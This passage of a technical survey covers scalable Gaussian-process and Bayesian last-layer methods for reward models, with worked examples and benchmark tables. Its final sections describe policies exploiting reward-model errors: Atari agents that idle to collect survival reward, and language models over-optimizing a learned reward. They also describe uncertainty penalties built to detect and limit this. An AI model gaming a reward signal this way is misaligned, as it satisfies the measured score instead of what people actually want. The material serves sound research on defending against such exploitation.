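A kernel that depends only on the difference between two steps is an average of cosine waves. Rahimi and Recht used this fact in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (2007) to replace kernels with short vectors. By Bochner's theorem, a continuous kernel of this kind with variance $s^2$ satisfies

$$\kappa(z,z')=s^2\,\mathbb E_{\omega}\big[\cos\big(\omega^\top(z-z')\big)\big],$$

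where the distribution of the frequency vector $\omega$ is the Fourier transform of the kernel, scaled to integrate to 1. For the squared-exponential kernel with length scale $\ell$, it is a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance $I/\ell^2$. The method draws $F$ frequencies once and gives each step $2F$ features:

$$\boldsymbol\phi(z)=\frac{s}{\sqrt F}\big[\cos\omega_1^\top z,\dots,\cos\omega_F^\top z,\;\sin\omega_1^\top z,\dots,\sin\omega_F^\top z\big]^\top .$$

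The inner product $\boldsymbol\phi(z)^\top\boldsymbol\phi(z')$ approximates the kernel because, by the identity $\cos a\cos b+\sin a\sin b=\cos(a-b)$, it is the average of $s^2\cos(\omega_j^\top(z-z'))$ over the $F$ frequencies. According to a variance formula in *On the Error of Random Fourier Features* (2015), the approximate kernel value for two unrelated steps is typically off by $s^2/\sqrt{2F}$. With 1,000 frequencies and $s=1$, the error is about 0.022, and halving it takes four times as many frequencies.

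The sum kernel benefits most, because a double sum of inner products is the inner product of two sums:

$$\sum_{t}\sum_{t'}\boldsymbol\phi(z_t)^\top\boldsymbol\phi(z'_{t'})=\boldsymbol\psi(\tau)^\top\boldsymbol\psi(\tau'),\qquad \boldsymbol\psi(\tau)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\boldsymbol\phi(z_t).$$

A program can therefore read each episode once, add up its step features and discard the steps. Its work grows with $T$ instead of $T^2$. With 1,000 frequencies, a million episodes require $10^{12}$ cosine and sine pairs, 200 times fewer than the step comparisons they replace. The model is now linear, so one weight vector $\mathbf w$ gives both the step rewards, $\mathbf w^\top\boldsymbol\phi(z)$, and the returns, $\mathbf w^\top\boldsymbol\psi(\tau)$. Adding a rating to a linear model takes the same amount of work however many ratings came before. *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) uses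 this property.

*Random Fourier Signature Features* (2023) constructs similar features for the signature kernel and also makes its computation scale linearly with episode length. Sirigiri and colleagues use these features to compare robot recordings when the full kernel matrix would take too long to compute.

The approximation works best for smooth functions. On census data with 18,000 examples, Rahimi and Recht's linear regression on random features took 36 seconds and had 5% error, while an exact kernel method took 13 minutes and had 9% error. On forest-cover data with 522,000 examples, the approximation had 11.6% error, compared with 2.2% for an exact method. Rahimi and Recht explain that Fourier features suit interpolation, while tasks like forest cover depend on memorizing individual examples. A reward that changes abruptly when the arm touches a wine glass may therefore need many more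 frequencies than one that changes gradually with the cup's position.

### Variance starvation

A model with too few features becomes certain about episodes unlike any it has seen. Wang, Gehring and colleagues (2017) named this variance starvation in *Batched Large-scale Bayesian Optimization in High-dimensional Spaces*. They approximated a one-dimensional Gaussian process with 1,000 Fourier features. The confidence bounds were reasonable with 100 observations but had degraded with 1,000. With 5,000, the approximation was far too confident where it had no data, while a full Gaussian process on the same observations was not.

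A model with $2F$ features has only $2F$ unknown weights, and each independent label determines one combination of them. Once there are as many precise, independent labels as features, all the weights are determined and the model has no uncertainty left. An exact Gaussian process has no such limit, because its kernel corresponds to infinitely many features.

A rough calculation shows how many features are enough. If 200 rated episodes are unrelated to one another and to a new episode, with prior variance 1 and negligible label noise, the new episode's score should keep its prior mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1. With random features, the expected variance falls to $1-n/(2F)$, and chance correlations with the rated episodes also move the mean away from 0.

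| Features ($2F$) | Standard deviation (should be 1) | Typical error in the mean (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 2,000 | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| 20,000 | 0.99 | 0.10 |

Ten features per rating nearly preserve the variance, but they still shift the score of an unfamiliar episode by a third of a prior standard deviation. A hundred per rating are safer. For the sum kernel, these ratios use the 200 rated episodes rather than their 200,000 steps, because each episode supplies only one label. At a hundred per rating, scoring the million episodes with 20,000 features requires $10^{13}$ cosine and sine pairs, 20 times fewer than the exact step comparisons.

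The problem's name makes it easy to overlook the errors in the mean. *Gaussian Processes and Statistical Decision-making in Non-Euclidean Spaces* (2022) calls the name misleading, since the same shortage of features can also make error bars far too wide. In its example, the mean oscillates where there is no data. In a reward model, such oscillations would give some unfamiliar episodes high scores that the labeled data doesn't support, and training would push the policy toward producing similar episodes.

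### Consistent draws over many episodes

Pathwise sampling draws a complete reward function without ever forming the $m\times m$ covariance matrix. Wilson, Borovitskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Sampling Functions from Gaussian Process Posteriors*, start with a random function $f$ from the prior and correct it so that it agrees with the ratings. For rated episodes $X$ with ratings $\mathbf y$, a posterior draw is

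$$f_{\text{post}}(x)=f(x)+\mathbf k(x)^\top(K+\sigma_n^2I)^{-1}\big(\mathbf y-f(X)-\boldsymbol\varepsilon\big),$$

where $\mathbf k(x)$ holds the covariances between $x$ and the rated episodes, and $\boldsymbol\varepsilon$ is a fresh draw of label noise. This identity, called Matheron's rule, dates from the 1970s. The procedure has three steps:

1. Draw random weights $\mathbf w\sim\mathcal N(\mathbf 0,I)$ and use $f(x)=\mathbf w^\top\boldsymbol\phi(x)$ as the prior function.
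2. Evaluate $f$ at the rated episodes, add simulated noise, and subtract the result from the real ratings.
3. Spread these differences to other episodes with the exact kernel.

In the earlier cup example, the expert gave +1 at distance 0 and −1 at distance 2. Suppose a prior draw has the values 0.5, 0.2 and −0.7 at distances 0, 2 and 6, and the simulated noise at the two rated episodes is 0.1 and −0.2. The differences between the ratings and the noisy draw are $1-0.5-0.1=0.4$ and $-1-0.2+0.2=-1.0$. After the correction, the draw has the values 0.85, −0.70 and −0.70. The first two are now close to the ratings, but the third has not changed because distance 6 is too far from the rated episodes for the ratings to affect it. Another draw might have +1.1 there, so uncertainty about unfamiliar episodes remains however many ratings there are.

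Splitting each draw this way avoids variance starvation. Random features represent only the prior, which they do well, and the correction has one kernel function per rating, so it grows with the data. The average over draws equals the exact posterior mean. Wilson and colleagues prove that the remaining error in the covariance shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of features. In their tests, draws from random features alone got worse as training points were added, while the pathwise draws stayed accurate or improved.

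With a kernel on summary features and 2,000 random features, one draw over a million episodes takes about two billion operations, or 0.2 seconds instead of three years. The saving comes from making the prior draw fast. *Pathwise Conditioning of Gaussian Processes* (2020) notes that Matheron's rule can otherwise look like a mere curiosity, because drawing from the joint prior normally takes more computation than drawing from the posterior directly. In a simulation of a biological neuron, Wilson and colleagues needed 20 seconds for a job that took ten hours with step-by-step conditioning, with similar accuracy.

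With the sum kernel, the correction can be computed exactly or with random features. The exact correction still needs all $2\times10^{14}$ step comparisons, though the same kernel values can be reused for any number of draws. Random features avoid these comparisons but bring back the risk of starvation, so they require the hundred features per rating suggested above. Either way, each draw assigns a reward to every step. Evaluating a policy under, say, 50 draws shows how much its value depends on the uncertainty that remains after fitting the ratings.

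### Inducing points for larger label sets

Two hundred labels become 200,000 if the expert scores every step, as Cabi and colleagues' annotators did by sketching a reward curve over each episode. The kernel matrix then has 40 billion entries, and an exact fit takes $8\times10^{15}$ operations. Inducing points reduce the computation by summarizing the reward function by its values $\mathbf u$ at $q$ reference inputs, where $q$ is much smaller than the number of labels $n$. The approximation assumes that once $\mathbf u$ is known, the labels give no further information about other scores.

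Titsias (2009), in *Variational Learning of Inducing Variables in Sparse Gaussian Processes*, chose the reference inputs by maximizing a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood:

$$\log p(\mathbf y)\;\ge\;\log\mathcal N\big(\mathbf y;\mathbf 0,\,Q+\sigma_n^2I\big)-\frac{1}{2\sigma_n^2}\operatorname{tr}(K-Q),\qquad Q=K_{nu}K_{uu}^{-1}K_{un}.$$

Here $K_{uu}$ holds the covariances among the inducing points, and $K_{nu}$ holds those between the labeled inputs and the inducing points. $Q$ is the part of the covariance $K$ that the inducing points can reproduce. The first term measures how well the summarized model explains the labels. The second penalizes the variance that the summary misses. Computing the bound takes about $nq^2$ operations. With 500 inducing points and the 200,000 step labels, that is $5\times10^{10}$ operations.

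Without the penalty, the inducing points act as extra kernel settings and can overfit. In *Variational Model Selection for Sparse Gaussian Process Regression*, an extended version of the paper, Titsias compared the bound with two earlier objectives that lack the penalty. On 20 training points, one of these objectives produced a curve that passed through every point and had erratic error bars, while the bound reproduced the exact Gaussian process.

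Far from every inducing point, the model returns to its prior even if the expert has rated an episode there. In the two-episode cup example, suppose the only inducing point is at distance 0. The episode at distance 2, which the expert rated −1, then gets a score of 0.10 ± 0.99 instead of the exact −0.90 ± 0.30. The lower bound on the log marginal likelihood is −12.3, while the true value is −3.0. Adding a second inducing point at distance 2 makes the bound exact. Losing the label makes the model too uncertain, which is usually a safer error than the false confidence of variance starvation.

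Using too few inducing points also inflates the estimated label noise. Titsias shows that the best value of $\sigma_n^2$ under the bound equals the apparent noise plus the average squared error of the summary. This makes predictions too smooth. It could also end rating collection too early under a rule like Daniel and colleagues', where collection stops when uncertainty is small relative to noise.

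An optimizer can place the points by moving them freely to raise the bound, but this becomes difficult when the inputs have many dimensions. A greedy search can instead pick them from the labeled inputs one at a time, and adding a point never lowers the bound. Greedy search also works with kernels that can't be differentiated with respect to their inputs, such as those for strings of symbols and some recordings of episodes. The points can also be cluster centers of the data.

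The number of points needed depends on how redundant the labels are. Titsias needed only 15 points for 200 one-dimensional examples, and the bound came within 0.01 of the true log marginal likelihood. On a housing dataset with 455 examples, getting close to the exact predictions took around 200 points. With 200 varied episodes there may be little redundancy, and the exact fit takes a millisecond anyway.

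Hensman, Fusi and Lawrence (2013), in *Gaussian Processes for Big Data*, made the method work with small batches of labels. They keep an explicit Gaussian $\mathcal N(\mathbf a,S)$ over the inducing values instead of integrating them out, which turns the bound into a sum with one term per label:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb E\big[\log p(y_i\mid f(x_i))\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal N(\mathbf a,S)\,\Vert\,p(\mathbf u)\big).$$

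The expectation is over the approximate posterior of each score, so the labels can also mark success or failure. An update with $B$ labels takes about $Bq^2+q^3$ operations, however many labels there are in total. In a test on the prices of 75,000 apartments, with 10,000 held out, a model with 800 inducing points placed by clustering had a mean squared error of 0.426. Exact Gaussian processes trained on random subsets of 1,200 apartments had an average error of 0.502.

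Inducing points can also speed up the sum kernel when the expert rates whole episodes. Law and colleagues, who inferred individual rates from group totals, placed their inducing points among the individual inputs rather than the groups. For robot episodes, this means comparing each step with $q$ reference steps instead of every step of every rated episode. With $q=500$, scoring the million episodes takes $5\times10^{11}$ comparisons, 400 times fewer than before. The version of their model that squares the Gaussian-process output is better calibrated than the exponential version, but it needs the full covariance among the inputs in a group. For a 1,000-step episode, that covariance has a million entries, while the exponential version needs only the 1,000 variances.

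### Recent methods for very large label sets

Current research mostly concerns label sets far larger than an expert could provide episode by episode. Iterative solvers repeatedly refine an estimate of $(K+\sigma_n^2I)^{-1}\mathbf y$ instead of factoring the matrix, so they approach the exact answer without inducing points. *Scalable Gaussian Processes* (Lin, 2025) combines them with pathwise sampling, which needs one linear solve per draw, regardless of how many locations the draw covers. The thesis reports speed-ups of up to 72 times over established methods and applications with up to five million examples.

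Rathore and colleagues' solver, ADASAP, updates the solution one block at a time, using an approximation of the kernel matrix for that block. They compared it with stochastic dual descent, a gradient method that needs less computation, and with preconditioned conjugate gradients, which uses the whole matrix at every step. The table gives root-mean-square error first and held-out log-likelihood second. For dual descent, it shows results from the best of three tested step sizes.

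| Dataset | Examples | ADASAP | Dual descent | Conjugate gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song | 464,000 | 0.752 / −1.12 | 0.767 / −1.15 | 0.752 / −1.12 |
| Benzene | 565,000 | 0.012 / 2.67 | 0.112 / 0.76 | 0.141 / 0.12 |
| Household electricity | 1,840,000 | 0.027 / 2.35 | 0.119 / 1.80 | 1.278 / −2.67 |

All three methods approximate the same posterior, so differences in their results reflect how far each solver got in the available time. An unfinished solution can ruin both the predictions and their stated uncertainty, as the last row shows. On 331 million taxi rides, ADASAP matched dual descent's error 14 hours sooner, in 45% less time. Memory limits prevented the team from computing log-likelihoods on this dataset, so the comparison covers only accuracy.

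Other methods keep a small summary but make it more flexible or reduce the computation it needs. *SIKA-GP* (2026) speeds up Gaussian processes stacked in layers. The time per pass through the data fell from 19.4 to 2.8 seconds on one dataset and roughly halved on two others, with nearly the same error and log-likelihood. *Inverse-Free Sparse Variational Gaussian Processes* (Cortinovis, Aitchison and colleagues, 2026) replaces the matrix factorization in inducing-point training with multiplications, which suit modern hardware. This method performs about as well as the standard one and can be faster when well tuned.

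Inducing points are no longer the most accurate option for large datasets. *The Theory and Practice of Highly Scalable Gaussian Process Regression* (2026) summarizes tests of a Gaussian process that uses only the nearest training examples for each prediction. It had lower error and better log-likelihood than inducing-point methods on all but one dataset, and needed much less computation to train. But each prediction comes from its own small model, so the method doesn't directly provide consistent draws over many episodes. *Scalable Gaussian process inference via neural feature maps* (2026) describes a method that trains a network to produce the features. This method was faster than both alternatives and often more accurate, but its regression tests report only squared error, which doesn't measure the quality of uncertainty estimates.

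*Triply-Scalable Equivariant Gaussian Process Modeling* (2026) illustrates a limit of inducing points. If their number stays at a fixed share of the labels, such as 10%, computation time still grows with the cube of the number of labels, only with a smaller constant. In its experiments, conjugate gradients were fastest for fitting and mean predictions, but on the largest training sets they took longer to compute the full predictive covariance than 10% inducing points did.

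The table matches these methods to the situations in which a reward model might need them.

| Situation | Method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of rated episodes, short list of features | Exact Gaussian process | None from computation |
| Hundreds of rated episodes, sum or signature kernel, long episodes | Random features added up over each episode | Variance starvation with fewer than about 100 features per rating |
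| Consistent draws over the whole archive | Pathwise sampling | Too few random features for the prior |
| New ratings arriving in rounds | Refit on the rated episodes, search a random subset, score the archive at the end | The subset may miss rare behavior |
| Step-by-step ratings, or more than about 10,000 labels | Inducing points with small batches | Labels far from every inducing point have little effect |
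| Hundreds of thousands of labels with little redundancy | Iterative solver with pathwise sampling | An unfinished solution distorts both scores and uncertainty |

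## Bayesian linear regression on frozen features

Random Fourier features turn a Gaussian process into a linear model on fixed features. A pretrained network can supply the features instead. A Bayesian linear head freezes the network, uses its last hidden layer's outputs as features, and computes a posterior over the weights of a linear reward function. Researchers also call this a Bayesian last layer or a neural-linear model. Deep kernels overfit when the ratings distort the features, which can't happen here if pretraining uses no expert ratings.

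### The posterior over head weights

Let $\phi(\tau)$ be the vector of $d$ features for episode $\tau$, and let its score be $\mathbf w^\top\phi(\tau)$ with the prior $\mathbf w\sim\mathcal N(\mathbf 0,\alpha^{-1}I)$. The matrix $\Phi$ has one row of features for each of the $n$ rated episodes, and the ratings $\mathbf y$ have noise variance $\sigma_n^2$. The posterior over $\mathbf w$ is Gaussian with covariance and mean

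$$V=\Big(\alpha I+\frac{1}{\sigma_n^2}\Phi^\top\Phi\Big)^{-1},\qquad \mathbf m=\frac{1}{\sigma_n^2}V\Phi^\top\mathbf y .$$

For an unrated episode with features $\phi_*$, the score has mean $\phi_*^\top\mathbf m$ and variance $\phi_*^\top V\phi_*$. The variance for the expert's next rating is larger by $\sigma_n^2$. If an episode's features are the sum of its step features, the same weights give both step rewards and returns, as with random Fourier features.

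Before any ratings arrive, the scores of two episodes have covariance

$$k(\tau,\tau')=\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\phi(\tau)^\top\phi(\tau').$$

The head is therefore a Gaussian process with a linear kernel, and the Gaussian-process formulas give exactly the same predictions. The Woodbury identity converts one form into the other:

$$V=\frac1\alpha\Big[I-\Phi^\top\big(\Phi\Phi^\top+\alpha\sigma_n^2I\big)^{-1}\Phi\Big].$$

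The first formula for $V$ requires inverting a $d\times d$ matrix, and the second an $n\times n$ matrix, so one can choose the smaller. With 100 labels and 4,096 features, inverting the 100 × 100 matrix takes about a million operations, compared with 69 billion for the 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. At ten billion operations per second, computing the variances of a million archived episodes takes about 42 seconds with the small matrix and 28 minutes with the large one.

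### What the variance measures

The variance measures how far an episode's features extend in directions that the rated episodes don't cover. Let $\mathbf u_1,\dots,\mathbf u_d$ be the eigenvectors of $\Phi^\top\Phi$, which are perpendicular directions in feature space, and let $\lambda_j$ be the sum of the rated episodes' squared components along $\mathbf u_j$. Then

$$\phi_*^\top V\phi_*=\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{(\mathbf u_j^\top\phi_*)^2}{\alpha+\lambda_j/\sigma_n^2}.$$

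If no rated episode has a component along $\mathbf u_j$, then $\lambda_j=0$ and the weight in that direction keeps its prior mean of zero and its prior variance of $1/\alpha$. A hundred episodes span at most 100 of the 4,096 directions, so at least 3,996 keep their prior variance.

Suppose a network has three features for the cup-stacking arm: whether the cup ends up on the rack, whether the gripper ends up above the rack, and whether the arm knocks over a wine glass. Let $\alpha=1$ and $\sigma_n^2=0.1$, and suppose the expert gives +1 to ten successful episodes in which the glass stays upright. Each episode has features (1, 1, 0). A second network is identical but ignores the glass, so its third feature is always 0.

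| Unrated episode | Features | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Racks the cup | (1, 1, 0) | 1.00 ± 0.10 |
| Hovers over the empty rack | (0, 1, 0) | 0.50 ± 0.71 |
| Racks the cup, knocks over the glass | (1, 1, 1) | 1.00 ± 1.00 |
| The same episode, second network | (1, 1, 0) | 1.00 ± 0.10 |

No rated episode contains a fallen glass, so with the first network, the feature direction for a fallen glass keeps its full prior variance. Subtracting one standard deviation lowers the episode's score from 1 to 0. With the second network, the episode's features resemble those of an ordinary success, so it still scores 0.90 after the subtraction. This is the same false confidence that feature collapse causes.

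Rating the episode doesn't fix the second network either. If the expert rates the episode −1, the model has eleven ratings for identical features and treats the disagreement as noise. It then scores both successes and accidents 0.81 ± 0.10. The only warning sign is that the expert's rating was six standard deviations below the model's prediction of 1.00 ± 0.33. Having the expert rate some randomly chosen episodes, as well as those the model is uncertain about, can reveal such errors.

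The variance also depends on the size of the features. Doubling every feature of an episode doubles its mean score and its standard deviation. An episode whose features are all zero gets a score of 0 with no uncertainty, even if its behavior is unusual. If a constant feature of 1 is added, such an episode instead gets the mean and uncertainty of that feature's weight.

### Evidence from optimization, bandits and regression

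Snoek, Rippel and colleagues (2015), in *Scalable Bayesian Optimization Using Deep Neural Networks*, used this kind of model to search for good settings for machine-learning systems. They trained a small network with an ordinary linear output layer, then replaced that layer with Bayesian linear regression, averaging over $\alpha$ and the noise variance by sampling. The time to fit this head grows only linearly with the number of observations.

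On five benchmark problems, with 50 to 200 evaluations each, Snoek and colleagues' search did about as well as one based on a Gaussian process. These budgets are similar to the number of ratings an expert might provide, but the benchmarks measured only the best result found, not calibration. Their network used the bounded tanh function because rectified linear units, whose outputs have no upper limit, could produce extremely large uncertainty. The network and the head learned from the same observations, and the head's variance excludes any uncertainty about the features.

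Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek (2018) compared many approximate posteriors on contextual bandits in *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown*. In these problems, an algorithm sees a description of a situation, chooses an action and learns the reward of that action only. Every method used Thompson sampling, which draws one model from the posterior and takes the action with the highest predicted reward under that model. No method performed best on every problem. Dropout and bootstrapping helped on some tasks but failed on hard synthetic tests of exploration.

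Methods that learn the features and the uncertainty together, such as variational inference over all the weights, had trouble because the algorithm must act before either has converged. A linear head allows the two to be learned separately. Riquelme and colleagues updated the head exactly after every observation and retrained the network only occasionally, and they called the approach "robust and easy-to-tune". This approach also suits reward models trained on an expert's ratings that arrive in rounds, since refitting the head after each round takes a fraction of a second.

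Ober and Rasmussen (2019), in *Benchmarking the Neural Linear Model for Regression*, found the method much harder to tune. They tested networks with one or two layers of 50 units on standard regression datasets, and on versions of those datasets with an artificial gap in the training inputs. A good model should be uncertain inside the gap. They compared three ways of obtaining the features:

- **Ordinary training:** fit the network with a normal output layer, then add the Bayesian head.
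- **Regularized marginal likelihood:** choose the network weights that make the labels most probable under the Bayesian head, with a penalty on large weights.
- **Marginal likelihood with unknown noise:** do the same, but give the noise variance its own prior and integrate it out.

The two-layer models with unknown noise did best on the standard datasets. On the gap datasets, ordinary training failed catastrophically in some cases, because it doesn't encourage features that distinguish inputs inside the gap from those outside. The regularized models did worst. One version of the unknown-noise model, with its prior settings tuned by a separate search, did best by far.

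Ober and Rasmussen found that, for every two-layer model, replacing tuned settings with sensible defaults significantly worsened the held-out log-likelihood on at least one dataset. Untuned variational inference and dropout were often competitive with the tuned linear heads on the standard datasets, though both have known problems representing uncertainty in gaps between training points. With 50 ratings, few labels are left for tuning, which favors features from a network already trained on other data.

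Integrating out the noise variance also addresses a weakness of the fixed-noise formulas, whose variance doesn't depend on the ratings. If $\sigma_n^2$ has an inverse-gamma prior with parameters $a_0$ and $b_0$, and the prior covariance of the weights is $\sigma_n^2cI$, the next rating follows a Student's t-distribution with $2a_n$ degrees of freedom, center $\phi_*^\top\mathbf m$ and squared scale

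$$\frac{b_n}{a_n}\big(1+\phi_*^\top\tilde V\phi_*\big),\qquad \tilde V=\Big(\tfrac1cI+\Phi^\top\Phi\Big)^{-1},$$

$$\mathbf m=\tilde V\Phi^\top\mathbf y,\qquad a_n=a_0+\frac n2,\qquad b_n=b_0+\frac12\big(\mathbf y^\top\mathbf y-\mathbf m^\top\tilde V^{-1}\mathbf m\big).$$

Ratings that the features can't explain increase $b_n$. In the wine-glass example, with $a_0=2$, $b_0=0.1$ and $c=10$, the single rating of −1 increases the scale for a new success from 0.14 to 0.53. However, $b_n/a_n$ multiplies the uncertainty of every episode equally, so we can tell from it that something is wrong but not which episodes are affected.

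### Variational last layers

Harrison, Willes and Snoek (2024), in *Variational Bayesian Last Layers*, train the network and an approximate posterior over the head weights, $\mathcal N(\mathbf m,S)$, at the same time. For numerical labels, the method maximizes a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood, which *Flexible Bayesian Last Layer Models Using Implicit Priors and Diffusion Posterior Sampling* (2024) writes out for small batches. Over a full set of labels it is

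$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\log\mathcal N\big(y_i;\mathbf m^\top\phi_i,\sigma_n^2\big)-\frac{\phi_i^\top S\phi_i}{2\sigma_n^2}\Big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal N(\mathbf m,S)\,\Vert\,p(\mathbf w)\big).$$

The first term rewards accurate predictions, the second penalizes uncertainty about labeled episodes, and the last keeps the weights close to their prior where the labels provide no information. The method needs no sampling, and the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of features. Harrison and colleagues report that it outperforms their baselines in accuracy, calibration and detection of unfamiliar inputs, on both regression and classification.

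With frozen features and numerical ratings, the best $\mathbf m$ and $S$ are the exact posterior mean and covariance, so the variational method offers no statistical advantage. It is useful when the labels are success marks, for which the posterior has no exact formula, or when the network must also be trained on the labels, which brings back the risk of overfitting.

Later work tries to relax the Gaussian assumption. *Flexible Bayesian Last Layer Models* uses implicit priors and diffusion-based sampling. *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026) argues that variational last layers can't represent skewed or heavy-tailed predictions, and that a linear head can't estimate uncertainty properly where data is sparse. The second criticism applies to any linear head fitted to a small set of ratings, because its uncertainty estimates can't account for what the network might have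 learned with more data.

### Bayesian REX: reward functions for Atari games

Brown and colleagues' method for bounding a policy's performance, Bayesian REX, is a linear head on frozen features. For each of five Atari games, they started with 12 mediocre recorded games, ranked by true score, which gives 66 comparisons. They trained a network to turn each game state into 64 features, froze it, and drew 200,000 weight vectors from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo. (Comparisons have no exact Gaussian posterior.)

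Frozen features make the sampling fast. The program adds up the features of each recorded game once, and testing a new weight vector then takes only 12 short inner products. Drawing 100,000 samples took about five minutes on a laptop. Standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning would have to train a new agent for every sample, and Brown and colleagues estimate that each agent would take more than ten hours to train.

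With so few comparisons, a network trained only to predict the rankings might discard features that matter. To keep the features diverse, Brown and colleagues added four tasks that need no labels: predicting which action connects two states, predicting the next state, estimating the time between two states, and reconstructing the image. The table compares the scores of policies trained on the learned rewards. For Bayesian REX, it gives the score of the better of two policies, one trained on the posterior mean reward and the other on the most probable reward. T-REX is an earlier method that fits a single reward function.

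| Game | Best recording | T-REX | Bayesian REX, ranking only | Bayesian REX, other tasks only | Bayesian REX, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 4,276 | 180 | 5,870 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 410 | 367 | 393 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 479 | 0 | 488 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 675 | 683 | 735 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,482 | 396 | 1,119 |

Features trained without the rankings were poor on Beam Rider and Space Invaders and useless on Enduro. Adding the label-free tasks to the rankings helped on three games and hurt on two, so the evidence for diverse features is mixed. On Enduro, the posterior mean reward gave a score of 488, while the most probable reward gave 135.

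The method estimates a policy's return under every sampled reward function by averaging the policy's summed features over 100 games and multiplying the result by each weight vector. The fifth percentile of these returns is a lower bound that should hold with 95% probability. Brown and colleagues tested this bound on agents trained on the true score, and on a policy that does nothing and so keeps some games running until they time out.

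| Game and policy | True score | Predicted mean return | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, trained on true score | 2,587 | 57.6 | 31.5 |
| Beam Rider, does nothing | 0 | 102.5 | −1,557.1 |
| Breakout, trained on true score | 41 | 13.9 | 6.2 |
| Breakout, does nothing | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 |
| Breakout, trained on learned reward | 401 | 98.2 | −370.2 |
| Seaquest, trained on true score | 888 | 55.8 | 25.3 |
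| Seaquest, does nothing | 0 | 2,471.6 | 842.5 |

The predicted returns are on an arbitrary scale, so only comparisons within a game are meaningful. On Beam Rider, the bound identified the useless policy even though its mean return was high. On Breakout, the bound also ruled out the best policy, which played far better than any recording and reached situations that the rankings didn't cover.

The bound failed on Seaquest, where a policy that did nothing lasted 99,994 steps and received about 0.025 points per step, almost the same rate as the trained agent, which survived for only 2,265 steps. Adding one ranked recording of doing nothing lowered that policy's bound from 842.5 to −578.2, so the features did distinguish the two behaviors. Before that, almost every sampled reward function rewarded survival. On Breakout, adding two ranked recordings similarly corrected the predictions for both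 misjudged policies.

Other errors went the same way. In Space Invaders, a human player who hid and never fired scored 0 but had a higher bound than one who shot some aliens and scored 315. The bounds ranked the two players correctly when Brown and colleagues compared only the first 600 steps of each game. On Beam Rider, the ranking was wrong even when both agents ran for 2,000 steps. A policy trained on the learned reward had a bound of 38.1 and a true score of 649, while an agent trained on the true score had a bound of 19.5 and a true score of 2,135. Training a policy on a reward model tends to find behavior that the model overrates, and here the policy's lower bound was also too high relative to the other agent's.

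The method works much better with the right features. In 100 random grid worlds with four known features, the average loss from following the learned reward fell from 0.42 with five ranked recordings to 0.02 with ten. Brown and colleagues state that their bounds assume good features and leave detecting a missing feature to future work.

### Last-layer uncertainty in language-model training

The same variance can warn that a language model is exploiting errors in its reward model. At the NeurIPS conference in 2024, Zhang, Ton and colleagues, in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, computed it from the last-layer features $e(x,y)$ of a prompt $x$ and response $y$:

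$$U(x,y)=b\sqrt{e(x,y)^\top M^{-1}e(x,y)},\qquad M=\lambda I+\sum_i e_ie_i^\top .$$

The sum covers every response in the reward model's training data. With $\lambda=\alpha\sigma_n^2$ and $b=\sigma_n$, $U$ is the posterior standard deviation of a Bayesian linear head. But the formula treats each response as if it had its own numerical rating, when the labels were actually comparisons. If a feature always has the same value in both responses being compared, the comparisons provide no information about its weight, but $U$ still falls as if they did.

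The team trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on human preferences and used its scores as the true reward, in place of human judgments. They used this model to relabel the training data for a 7-billion-parameter reward model, then deliberately corrupted 30% of the labels. They then trained a language model on the smaller model's rewards and checked whether uncertainty rose with the gap between the two reward models' scores. The two datasets were dialogues with an assistant and summaries of Reddit posts.

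| Uncertainty estimate | Correlation with reward gap, dialogues | Correlation with reward gap, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer of one 7-billion-parameter model | 0.984 | 0.994 |
| Ensemble of three 7-billion-parameter models | 0.980 | 0.909 |
| Ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models | 0.787 | −0.594 |

The last layer matched or beat an ensemble that needs three times as many parameters. The correlations between its uncertainty and the gap overstate how well it identifies individual bad responses, because both tend to grow as training proceeds. A Gaussian process on the same features did about as well on dialogues, but on summaries its uncertainty rose early, while the rewards were still accurate.

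For policy training, Zhang, Ton and colleagues look for the head weights within the uncertainty region that are worst for the policy as a whole. Let $\mathbf g$ be the policy's average features minus those of a set of reference responses, and $\hat{\mathbf w}$ the fitted head weights. The worst-case advantage over the references is

$$\mathbf g^\top\hat{\mathbf w}-b\sqrt{\mathbf g^\top M^{-1}\mathbf g}.$$

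This penalty is never larger than the average of the separate penalties for each response, because uncertainties in opposite directions cancel, as in the example of steps A and B, where the step rewards were uncertain but their sum was known.

The value of $b$ is tuned rather than derived from the posterior, so the penalty is not a calibrated interval. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports trying four values of $b^2$ from 1 to 15 and choosing the one that kept uncertainty stable and gave the highest reward on validation prompts.

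In the final test, the reward models learned from real human preferences. GPT-4 compared the policies' responses in both orders, and three people voted whenever its two verdicts differed or it declared a tie. The table shows the percentage of prompts the first method won and lost, with ties omitted.

| Comparison | Dialogues (200 prompts) | Summaries (100 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty per response against no penalty | 33.5 to 27.0 | 50 to 30 |
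| Worst-case method against no penalty | 31.0 to 20.0 | 75 to 18 |
| Worst-case method against no penalty, both with references | 35.5 to 25.0 | 55 to 39 |
| Worst-case method against ensemble of three 7-billion-parameter models | 29.3 to 21.9 | 60 to 33 |

Much of the large win on summaries came from the reference responses, which were good on that dataset. When both methods used the references, the advantage shrank to 55 against 39, and two equally good policies would differ by that much by chance about one time in eight. The ensemble in the last row had no references, so that comparison also favors the worst-case method.

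These reward models learned from tens of thousands of comparisons, enough to cover most directions in feature space. With 100 labels and 4,096 features, nearly all directions would keep their prior variance, so $\alpha$ would largely determine how uncertain the model is about unfamiliar responses.

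## Laplace approximations for reward networks

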